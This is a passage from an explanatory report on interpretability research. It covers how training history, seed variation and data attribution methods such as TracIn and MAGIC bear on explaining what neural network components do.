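Training history can therefore be evidence for a statement about what a component does now, but it can't be part of what makes the statement true. Similarly, a building's plans are evidence about which walls hold up the roof, but they may be out of date, and an engineer who could measure every force in the building wouldn't need them. Nobody can yet trace everything that happens in a large network, so indirect evidence such as training history is valuable.

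The reason P exists differs between the two histories. In the first network, P developed when nothing else tracked the sum. In the second, Q already tracked it, so P needs some other explanation. Changing the data or the seed might also have affected the two networks' training differently.

Whether P has the same function in both networks depends on whether function is defined partly by history. Some philosophers of biology define a trait's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it, so the heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. By a definition of this kind, P could have different functions in the two networks. The choice of definition doesn't change any prediction about what either network will do.

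### Neurons that were useful once

The standard example of a misattributed function is the class-selective neuron in image networks. Researchers measure selectivity by comparing a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the other classes:

selectivity = (average for top class − average for the rest) / (average for top class + average for the rest)

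A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested whether networks need selective neurons by adding a loss term that penalized selectivity throughout training. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. Every network performed worse when the loss term rewarded selectivity instead.

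They chose this method because ablation, however refined, can't show whether a network would have learned just as well without a given neuron. It only shows what happens when the neuron is removed from a network that developed with it in place.

It is odd that networks develop class-selective neurons if they don't need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason in the training history of a 50-layer network learning to classify ImageNet photographs. Selectivity rose sharply during the first of 90 epochs. Over the next few epochs it fell quickly in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last group of layers.

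They also penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting the penalty at different points in training. A strong penalty from the beginning lowered accuracy for the rest of training, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it started after the first epoch. When they applied it from the start and removed it after a few epochs, the network took 20 or more epochs to recover.

The proposed explanation for why selectivity helps early in training is speculative. During the first epochs, the early and late layers have very similar activity, which suggests that the network is close to linear. Neurons in the early layers may provide crude shortcuts to the answer, which the later layers use until something better develops.

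In the interview, Saphra says that preventing selective neurons from developing improves performance, which seems to contradict the harm that Ranadive and colleagues found. The strength of the penalty explains part of the difference. In the 50-layer network, a penalty of strength 1 had little effect whenever it started, while strengths of 5 or more did harm if applied from the first epoch. Leavitt and Morcos found an improvement with milder penalties in a smaller network.

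This case supports the first premise of the developmental argument well, but the third less so. Ablating neurons in trained networks had already shown that selective neurons in the early and middle layers mattered less than randomly chosen ones, and Ranadive and colleagues confirmed this. So a causal test on the final weights was enough to correct the mistake, and the training history explained why the neurons were there.

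Selective neurons in the last layers remained more important than random ones throughout training, so "left over" is also too strong a description of all selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study in which ablating selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

### Preventing a structure from forming

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) shows what intervening during training can add. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer with about 110 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. If the hidden word is "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure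 and measure it by how often the attention pattern correctly identifies the word that each word is grammatically attached to.

The loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000 with every seed. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this drop, and the models' accuracy on BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, jumped shortly afterwards. Both jumps also appeared with continuous measures, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them.

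The order suggests that the attention pattern led to the grammatical skill, but one could have followed the other for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention to grammatically related words

A positive λ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. They compared the models after 100,000 steps, averaging over three seeds:

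| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

With lasting suppression, the sudden gain in grammar never came, though the model still scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues say it eventually found other ways to represent some of the abilities. When suppression was temporary, its effect on the attention pattern itself depended on how long it lasted. A short period made the jump earlier and larger, while longer periods made it later and smaller until it disappeared.

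Briefly suppressing syntactic attention improved the loss slightly, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues infer that syntactic attention competes with some other useful strategy. When they suppressed it, there was a separate early drop in the loss at around step 6,000. Stopping the suppression during that drop produced the worst models.

Suppressing syntactic attention during training, unlike ablating it in a finished model, lets the model develop an alternative as it trains. The model still ended up worse at grammar, which is evidence that syntactic attention matters for learning grammar. Studying only a finished model would also not have revealed that syntactic attention competes with another strategy.

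But this experiment can't replace ablation, because a structure that was necessary for learning may no longer be in use. The two kinds of test answer different questions, and their results can combine in four ways:

| | Preventing it during training does harm | Preventing it does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it at the end does harm | needed for learning and still in use | in use, but replaceable if the network had learned without it |
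| Removing it at the end does little harm | needed only for learning | a by-product |

Class-selective neurons in the early layers belong roughly in the bottom left cell. Syntactic attention probably belongs in the top left, since Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pruning specialized heads did more damage than pruning other heads. But harm from a single ablation doesn't prove that a component contributes to the answer, as the network with L and C shows.

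The intervention may also have removed more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together, so a penalty on attending to them also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues suggest that early suppression makes the model treat the sentence as a bag of words, without regard to distance. This loss of local information might partly explain the lower grammar score.

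### Dividing the credit for learning

Both experiments tested a structure that someone had already noticed. A more general approach is to calculate how much each part of the network contributed to learning, without deciding in advance what to look for. Lan, Liu and colleagues, in *LCA* (2019), introduced loss change allocation, which divides each fall in the loss among the weights:

a weight's share = slope of the loss for that weight × change in that weight

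For example, suppose that two weights both increase by 0.1 in one step:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −2 | 0.5 | |
| Change | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Share of the change in loss | −0.2 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

The first weight's movement lowered the loss by 0.2, while the second's raised it. A weight's movement can raise the loss when a batch of examples is unrepresentative, when the optimizer's running average still reflects an older direction, or when the step is too long. The weights' contributions add up to the total change in loss, so we can sum them over a neuron, a layer or a whole training run. POLCA, the method for finding hidden gains, applies the same idea to single examples, and to directions in weight space instead of individual weights.

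Multiplying the initial slope by the change in the weight is inaccurate when the slope changes during the step. In the one-weight network used earlier, the first step moved the weight from 1 to 1.8 and reduced the loss from 16 to 5.76, a fall of 10.24. Multiplying the initial slope of −16 by 0.8 gives a fall of 12.8. Lan and colleagues correct this by also measuring the slope halfway through the step and at the end, then averaging the three slopes with the halfway one counted four times. Here the slopes are −16, −12.8 and −9.6, and their average is −12.8. Multiplying that by 0.8 gives −10.24, which is exactly the actual change in loss.

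They applied the method to small networks that classified handwritten digits or CIFAR10 photographs. In a typical step, only 50 to 58% of the weights that had any effect helped. Individual weights switched between helping and hurting, and most helped only about half the time. In a 20-layer residual network, the last layer hurt overall. When they froze that layer at its starting values, the other layers helped less, but the network still improved more overall.

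That result also shows why a layer's share of the credit is not the same as the effect of ablating it, since changing one layer changed what the others contributed. The two-layer linear network is a clearer example. If its weights v and w start out equal, each gets exactly half the credit for learning. But the output is v × w, so setting either weight to 0 makes the output 0 and removes everything the network learned.

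The other obstacle is the amount of computation. The method requires computing the slope of the loss over the entire training set at every step, and at least once more between steps. Lan and colleagues describe it as considerably slower than training itself but manageable for small and medium networks. For a language model trained once on trillions of tokens, it would be infeasible without drastic sampling.

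### How much freedom a component's weights have

The local learning coefficient describes a component's state at one checkpoint instead of dividing up a change. It measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss as low as it is. Consider all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount t of the current loss, and see how much their volume shrinks when t is halved:

coefficient = −log₂(volume within t/2 / volume within t), as t approaches 0

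Four simple losses, each with its minimum at 0, show how this works:

| Loss | Volume remaining when t is halved | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 71% | 0.5 |
| w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom | 84% | 0.25 |
| v² + w² | 50% | 1 |
| v², where w makes no difference | 71% | 0.5 |

A low coefficient means that the weights can vary a lot without affecting the loss, so it takes less information to specify them. Nobody can calculate the volumes for a real network, so researchers make many small random changes to the weights and measure the average rise in loss.

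Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, calculated a separate coefficient for each attention head by varying only that head's weights. Their model was a two-layer attention-only transformer trained on part of the Pile. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier divided its training into five stages, partly by using the coefficient for the whole network. The model first learned bigrams, then longer phrases and phrases with gaps. It then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads, and finally settled.

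The heads' coefficients were similar at first and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves over training, the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. Heads that carry out a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low coefficients, while heads that memorize many phrases ended with high ones.

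Measuring the loss on a particular kind of text can also reveal differences between heads. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on the full training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head and looked at the passages where the loss rose most. For the head with the higher coefficient on code, those passages contained more punctuation and special characters.

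Wang and colleagues also found evidence of a previously undescribed circuit. They suspected that the model learned complicated phrases by coordinating heads in different layers, and that this would displace what the heads had learned about simple phrases. They tested this by calculating the coefficients on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler phrases. From the third stage on, these coefficients fell relative to those for ordinary text. They fell in the eventual previous-token and induction heads because those heads changed role, having helped to predict simple phrases at step 8,500. The fall in the first layer's phrase-memorizing heads was more surprising, and it led them to propose the circuit, which they then examined with other methods.

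Here the shapes of the curves over training helped the team notice heads that they would not have singled out from the final values. But the coefficient doesn't show what a head computes, so the team relied on attention patterns and ablation for that. The estimate also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. It is not yet known whether the method separates heads as neatly in a large model.

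### When the same job moves to different heads

An attribution may be correct for one checkpoint of one run and wrong for the next. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues, who followed circuits through training in models of different sizes. The general algorithm tended to stay the same, while the components that implemented it changed considerably. The induction heads that dropped out of OLMoE and Pythia during training are examples of this change.

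Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention heads differ between seeds. They trained 26 varieties of small language model, with 7 million to 124 million parameters, from 50 seeds for most and five for the largest. To score a head, they compared its attention patterns on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, kept the similarity of the best match, and averaged it over all the other runs. A score of 1 means every run has a head with identical patterns.

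In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was about 1 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable in the deeper models, and their heads differed most from one another. In later layers, the unstable heads tended to be more important to the model's predictions, though the correlations were small and noisy.

A score of 0.70 shows less agreement than it seems to. Language models attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so any two heads agree completely on the first token and partly on the next few. For example, one head might always attend to the first token while another spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. These heads do quite different things, but their similarity by this measure is 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as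 prompts grew longer, and some of that fall may come from the way the measure depends on prompt length.

Training with the optimizer AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, made heads substantially more stable in the deeper models but hardly changed how well those models predicted text. So two developers could train equally good models, and the circuits reported for one could be much easier to find again than those reported for the other.

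Differences between runs also need interpretation, because one run may simply be slower than another. In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra describes how she and her co-authors found that text classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. One cluster might have been an earlier stage that every model passes through. They needed intermediate checkpoints, not just the final weights, to see that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others did move to the better cluster.

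Saphra argues in Quanta Magazine that if a structure and a behaviour vary together across many training runs that differ only in random seed, they are probably linked. It is less safe to infer from a lack of correlation that they are unrelated. In the BERT study, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with grammatical ability across seeds, yet suppressing it harmed grammar. A threshold could explain both results. If every normal run has enough syntactic attention, small differences above that level won't matter. The finding that encouraging more of it didn't improve the grammar score fits this explanation.

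### Plausible results from untrained networks

The use of training history that takes the least compute needs only the starting point, a network with the same architecture and random weights. A researcher applies the same method to this network and compares the results. If they look just as convincing, they can't be evidence of anything the trained network learned.

Several popular methods do poorly on this control. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2018 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to the output, and later research on sparse autoencoders. Both methods produce plausible interpretations of untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this problem for sparse autoencoders, using scores that measure how well a written explanation of a feature agrees with the inputs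 that activate it.

An untrained network can do well on such a score because its activity still depends on its input. In the experiment with bit strings, a probe could read the easy feature from a random network almost perfectly. Random layers scramble the input but don't erase its structure, so a method that looks for patterns may find patterns that were already in the text.

A score that fails the control can't separate what the network learned from what was already in its input. The features found in the trained network may still be meaningful. Ablation is less vulnerable to this problem when it measures the loss of a skill, because an untrained network has no skill to lose.

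### Choosing what to attribute behaviour to

If heads and neurons change from run to run, they may be the wrong units of explanation. Biderman and colleagues say that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes an implementation detail, and that a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays the same across runs. But the general mechanisms can vary too, as they did in the models close to an emergence threshold. A description of only what all runs share would leave out whatever makes one model fail where another succeeds.

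A component can be a direction in activation space, which is a combination of neurons, instead of a single neuron. Leavitt and Morcos needed to check directions too, because training a network to reduce selectivity in single neurons might have only spread each class over several neurons. They looked for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity and found that it had fallen there as well.

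Principal components are the most common choice of direction, but they can be hard to follow through training. Two invented cases compare them with neurons. Both concern a layer of two neurons, in which feature F at first affects only neuron 1:

| What happens during training | Neurons | First principal component |
|---|---|---|
| F's direction turns by 53 degrees, with no other activity | neuron 1's share of F's variance falls from 100% to 36% | follows F throughout |
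| F stays the same, with a variance of 4, while feature G in neuron 2 grows from a variance of 1 to 9 | neuron 1 still tracks F | switches from F to G |

In the first case, a researcher watching neuron 1 would wrongly conclude that the network was losing the feature. In the second, a researcher watching the first component would think its function had changed, when the two features had only swapped ranks. When both variances are 4, the components aren't well defined, because every direction explains the same amount of variance. Following one feature by its effect on the output avoids both mistakes, but the researcher has to know which feature to follow.

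Bali and colleagues suggest looking at the running total to which all heads add their outputs, because it was more similar across seeds than the heads were. This comparison needs caution because they measured the running total with a different kind of similarity score, which a few high-variance directions can dominate. The totals might therefore score as similar even if many smaller features differ between seeds.

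The right unit also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how transformers in general learn to copy text should prefer a description that holds across random seeds, but disabling copying in a particular model requires finding the heads that do it there.

### The case for the final weights

The post-hoc view is strongest when the goal is to predict or edit one particular model. The thought experiment with identical weights shows that what a model does with a given input depends only on its current weights. If a causal test shows that changing a component removes a harmful behaviour and leaves the rest intact, it makes no practical difference when the component formed or what it once did. Checkpoints are also unavailable for most deployed models, while whoever runs the model has its final weights.

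Saphra concedes that some claims need no observation of training, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. She also says that causal claims require interventions, and that watching a network develop is not a substitute for them. Biderman and colleagues likewise accept that developers under pressure to deploy often need quick fixes to finished models.

They object that such fixes tend to be fragile. They cite research in which safety training failed when users asked about forbidden subjects in the past tense or in a less common language. Another example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which left the model's own bias in place.

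These failures show that it is risky to suppress a behaviour without understanding its cause, but not that the missing knowledge was historical. Testing whether a model still refuses a request when its tense changes doesn't require checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues also recommend testing explanations on unfamiliar kinds of input, where an explanation should still predict what the model does if it describes a real mechanism rather than a coincidence. This is good advice, but following it requires only the final weights.

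Post-hoc tests are less adequate when the question is about the next model. A developer who disables a head in one model learns little about whether the behaviour will return after retraining with a new seed, or which head will produce it. To prevent the behaviour from developing, the developer needs to know what in the data or training procedure causes it and when, which no experiment on a single set of final weights can establish.

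## How the influence of a training example depends on when it is seen

One way to find out what in the training data causes a behaviour is to measure the influence of individual examples. An example's influence on a prediction is the change that training on it causes in that prediction. Each training step starts from the weights produced by earlier steps, so the same example can have different influences early and late in a run.

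### Adding up influence over checkpoints

Loss change allocation divides each change in the loss among the network's weights. TracIn, the method introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), divides it among the training examples instead. It credits each training example with the change in the loss on a chosen test example during the steps that use that training example. If every step uses a single training example, the credits add up exactly to the total change in the loss on the test example.

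Measuring this directly would mean choosing the test examples before training and checking them at every step. The practical version estimates it from saved checkpoints:

influence ≈ sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (slopes for training example · slopes for test example)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. It is positive if a small step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers the loss on the test example.

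In an invented example, a network learns whether animals move and whether they have fur. Dogs and sparrows both move, but only dogs have fur. The network's internal activity is still the same for both animals, so it makes the same predictions about them. A separate weight sets each prediction. The loss is half the squared error, so its slope for each prediction is the prediction minus the right answer. The learning rate is 0.1.

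| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions for "moves" and "has fur" | 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 0.5 |
| Slopes for dog | −0.6, −0.8 | 0, −0.5 |
| Slopes for sparrow | −0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0.5 |
| Dot product | 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 | −0.25 |
| Contribution of dog to sparrow | +0.020 | −0.025 |

Training on the dog helped with the sparrow at one checkpoint and did slightly more harm at the other. The two effects nearly cancel, so the total of −0.005 makes the dog's influence look negligible.

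Garima and colleagues found signs of such changes over time in a network trained on CIFAR10 photographs, 10% of which they had deliberately mislabelled. They ranked the photographs by how much each influenced its own loss, since other examples do little to help the network learn a wrong label. More than 80% of the mislabelled photographs were in the top fifth of the ranking. But there were more deer and frogs near the top at the 30th checkpoint, and more trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

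The choice of checkpoints therefore affects the result. Barez and colleagues warn that using only a few may make the estimates less accurate. In a digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did, because the slopes are small once the loss has flattened.

### The average run and the run that took place

A training example's contribution can mean its average effect when the network is retrained many times on reshuffled data, or its effect in the run that produced a particular model.

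In the one-weight network with examples A and B, for example, the weight starts at 1, which is already right for B, so training on B alone doesn't change it.

| Order | Final weight | Final weight without A | Contribution of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| B, then A | 1.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

If both orders are equally likely, A contributes 0.64 on average, which is not what it contributed in either run. The step on A moves the weight by 0.8 both times, but a later step on B preserves only part of the change:

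fraction preserved = 1 − learning rate × curvature = 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6

The order of the data in any one run doesn't affect the average, because the average includes every order. It does affect what A contributed in the run that took place, because A came at one particular point in that run. (A deliberate curriculum is an exception, since its order is part of the training procedure and stays the same in every run.)

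*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that most methods define influence by changing the training set, while TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows the weights over time. TracIn therefore doesn't quite answer either question. In the first order above, dividing the weight's movement this way would credit A with 0.8 and B with −0.32, but B would not have moved the weight at all if A had not come first.

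Garima and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method does not rely on removing examples. If the data contain near-copies of an example, removing one may change nothing even though the copies matter together, much as ablating one of two redundant components can change nothing. They also point out that the checkpoint version ignores when the run used each example, which they regard as an improvement because another run would use a different order. But this makes the method less suitable for explaining one particular run.

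In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fix the initial weights and the order of the data, so that only changes to the data can change the model. They then calculate how the trained model's prediction would change if an example were given slightly more or less weight, following the effect through all the later training steps.

To test the method, they removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For a small image network trained on CIFAR10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. Part of the gap may arise because the older methods were meant to answer a different question, which was to predict averages. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers commonly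 confuse the two questions.

### Why influence peaks and changes sign

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) track influence through training instead of treating it as a single total, an approach they call stagewise data attribution. At each checkpoint, they made many small random changes to the weights, as researchers do to estimate the local learning coefficient, and recorded the loss on every example. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, giving one more weight in training should lower the loss on the other. The paper gives helpful influence a negative sign, but this report gives it a positive sign, as in TracIn.

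Its main prediction concerns a transition between two solutions, an old one and a new one. If p is the probability of the new solution, then

influence = average influence within the two solutions + p × (1 − p) × change in loss on example 1 × change in loss on example 2

The changes are the differences in loss between the old solution and the new one. The factor p × (1 − p) is 0.25 when the solutions are equally likely, but only 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition, and the peak is strongest for the examples whose losses change most. If the new solution is better for one example and worse for the other, the last term is negative and can reverse the sign of the total.

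Lee and colleagues tested this on the kind of data that Saxe and colleagues used to study how networks learn categories. A two-layer linear network learned 15 features of eight living things. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow's features during the first stage but hindered that learning during the second.

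The earlier example with "moves" and "has fur" shows how this can happen. At checkpoint 1, the biggest error the two animals share is that the network underestimates how likely they are to move, so correcting it for the dog also corrects it for the sparrow. At checkpoint 2, the network already predicts that both move, but it still has to learn that the dog has fur. Learning this makes the prediction for the sparrow worse, because the network still represents both animals the same way. The interference ends once the two animals activate different neurons, since a training step on the dog then changes weights that don't affect the prediction for the sparrow.

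The random-change method agreed with a mathematical derivation and with retraining the network without the dog. This agreement is a little weaker than it looks, because the team plotted results from the sampling settings that best matched retraining. But the retraining results show a reversal by themselves.

In a further experiment, they left out the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. This harmed learning about the cat most at around epoch 3,000 and helped it most at around epoch 6,000. For the sparrow, the critical time came earlier. They measured the loss only while the dog was missing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects lasted.

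### Influence in small language models

The language-model results come from much smaller models than most of those in the implicit curriculum study. Lee and colleagues used Pythia's 14-million-parameter model and sorted tokens into classes such as opening brackets, closing brackets, word endings and tokens that complete a repeated pattern. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two classes began to interfere with each other as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence of repeated patterns on one another began to grow by step 128, peaked at around step 30,000 and then declined.

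Most of Pythia's published checkpoints are too far apart to show how this influence relates to the formation of induction heads. The team therefore trained another 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps. Influence between repeated sequences rose sharply as the induction heads formed, but the heads' scores began to rise just before this increase. In this case, measuring influence would not have detected their formation earlier than measuring the heads directly.

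The best evidence that timing matters comes from an intervention in a model with 3 million parameters. The team made repeated patterns count four times as much in the loss for 500 steps, starting at different points in training:

| When repeated patterns counted more | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Before about step 1,500 | delayed, or no stable heads |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | formed much as usual, but stayed strong for longer |
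| From step 4,000 or 5,000 | formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of about 7,000 |

All the runs had the same initial weights and data order, so random differences between runs can't explain the results. But this also means the experiment used only one seed, and the best time might be different with another.

The paper also warns that a training example's helpful and harmful contributions can cancel out in a total such as TracIn's, as they nearly do in the dog and sparrow case. The total may still be a fair estimate of the example's overall effect, but it can hide that the example was important at two stages.

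### Tracing attention heads to training text

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) start from a component of the model rather than from its output, as most data attribution methods do. They first score how well an attention head does its job. For an induction head, the score is how strongly its output favours the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. They then calculate which changes to the head's weights would raise the score, and look for training passages that push the weights in that direction. They also correct for the curvature of the loss, because the weights move further where the loss is flatter.

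They retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters and ranked all the passages from the period in which the heads formed, roughly a million per model. To check the ranking, they trained again, either ignoring about the top tenth of the passages or adding extra copies of them. Ignoring these passages delayed or weakened induction heads and previous-token heads, while repeating them made the heads form faster. Doing the same with random passages had little effect.

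The highest-ranked passages for induction heads were very repetitive. They included XML, LaTeX, code, database records and meaningless strings of repeated letters. The passages the method selected had a stronger effect than others matched for repeated pairs and triples of tokens, among other properties, which suggests that repetition alone does not explain their effect.

Chen and colleagues show the effects of the natural passages as curves and give exact figures for a follow-up with artificial text. They used another language model to extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-ranked passages for the smallest Pythia model, then wrote programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the induction score, which measures attention to the token the head should copy:

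| Model | Score without added text | Score with added text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12% |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 11% |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 16% |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 10% |

Patterns extracted with the 160-million-parameter model itself raised its score by only 3%. These scores are from the end of the period studied, not the end of training. In the experiments with natural passages, the heads eventually reached similar scores whether the team removed the passages or repeated them, so the choice of text affected how fast the heads formed more than how strong they became.

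### What the training text explains about a head

Retraining a model with and without particular passages can show which text helped an attention head to form, which ablating the trained head can't. Passages selected for one induction head also affected other induction heads, much more than they affected heads with other functions. An explanation in terms of text may therefore apply to another training run even if different heads do the copying there.

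The induction score still rose even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of the passages during the critical period. This method did not find a small set of passages that the heads needed in order to form, and there may be no such set.

The models also became better at using earlier text to predict later words when the same interventions sped up the formation of induction heads, and worse when they slowed it. This supports the link that Olsson and colleagues found, but repetitive text might also improve the use of context in some other way, and the paper acknowledges that hidden factors could be involved.

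The attribution to single heads is less clear in the largest model the team retrained, which has 160 million parameters. After an intervention, some of its heads became weaker while others became stronger, possibly compensating. The method also uses only a head's own weights, so it leaves out passages that affect the head indirectly by changing earlier layers.

High-ranked passages were spread evenly over the period studied, and passages from its beginning, middle and end all helped when the team moved them to steps 1,400–1,500. This experiment varied which part of the period the passages came from but always trained the model on them at the same point, whereas Lee and colleagues varied when the model trained on repeated patterns. The result is compatible with the finding that timing matters if useful text is available throughout but has a different effect at different stages.

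### Memorization and recency

Memorization is a simpler test of whether timing matters, because researchers can check whether a model reproduces a passage word for word. Biderman and colleagues report that the Pythia team expected models to be more likely to memorize passages from later in training, but its first experiments found that order made no difference. They add that Lesci and colleagues in 2024 and Kuditipudi and colleagues in 2026 used more refined methods and found the predicted effect.

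The formula for the fraction preserved suggests one reason for this. If each later step preserves 60% of a change, only about 8% is left after five steps. But real networks have many weights, and later steps may barely change some of them, so old examples can still have lasting effects. Repeating a passage also renews its effect. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models gradually forget earlier data unless they train on it again, and that measured memorization spikes at the end of training.

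Recency only partly explains why the timing of an example matters. In one cited study, models absorbed new passages most readily about 10 to 20% of the way through training, which for Pythia would be between about steps 14,000 and 29,000. Models earlier in training may not have learned enough about language to store a passage efficiently, while later ones may have less spare capacity. A passage seen in this period could have a strong influence at first that later fades, because most of training is still to come.

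Other research they cite found that later checkpoints memorize more readily, even when the text is unlike the training data. This finding is hard to reconcile with an early peak. They note that no theory yet combines capacity, knowledge of language and competition from other data to predict how much a model will memorize.

Verbatim memorization also generally requires a fair amount of repetition. When a model appears to have memorized a passage after seeing it once, the passage often involves a template or a common phrase that the model can reconstruct. A study of recency therefore has to separate passages the model stored from ones it could have guessed.

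### Cost and scale

TracIn needs the slopes for every training example at every checkpoint it uses. For a language model trained in one pass through its data, calculating them for the whole dataset at a single checkpoint takes about as much computation as training did. Researchers can save computation by using fewer examples, fewer checkpoints or only some layers, but they may then miss the influence they are looking for.

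Following an example's effect through every later step also takes a lot of computation. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the calculation behind MAGIC takes about as much as training itself. One calculation can estimate the effect of removing any set of examples, but only on one measured output. Explaining a single output of the larger Olmo 3 model could therefore cost about as much as the $2.75 million training run. The method also requires small changes to the data to have smooth, predictable effects on the result, and Ilyas and Engstrom say many standard training procedures need adjustment to ensure this.

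Ranking passages for a single attention head takes much less compute. Chen and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours for the 14-million-parameter model and 384 for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Retraining to check the ranking takes far more, and they did not do it for either OLMo-2 model they studied. The top passages in those models still contained repetition, often of a more abstract kind, such as lists of months with a number after each. This makes the rankings plausible but doesn't show that the passages caused the heads to form.

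The evidence that influence changes sign in language models comes from models with 14 million parameters, and the experiment on when to emphasize repeated patterns used one with 3 million. The largest models anyone has retrained to check which text attention heads learn from have 160 million. MAGIC was tested on a language model with 2 billion parameters, but in fine-tuning, which is far shorter than pretraining. None of these studies shows when a given example mattered during the full pretraining of a model with billions of parameters.
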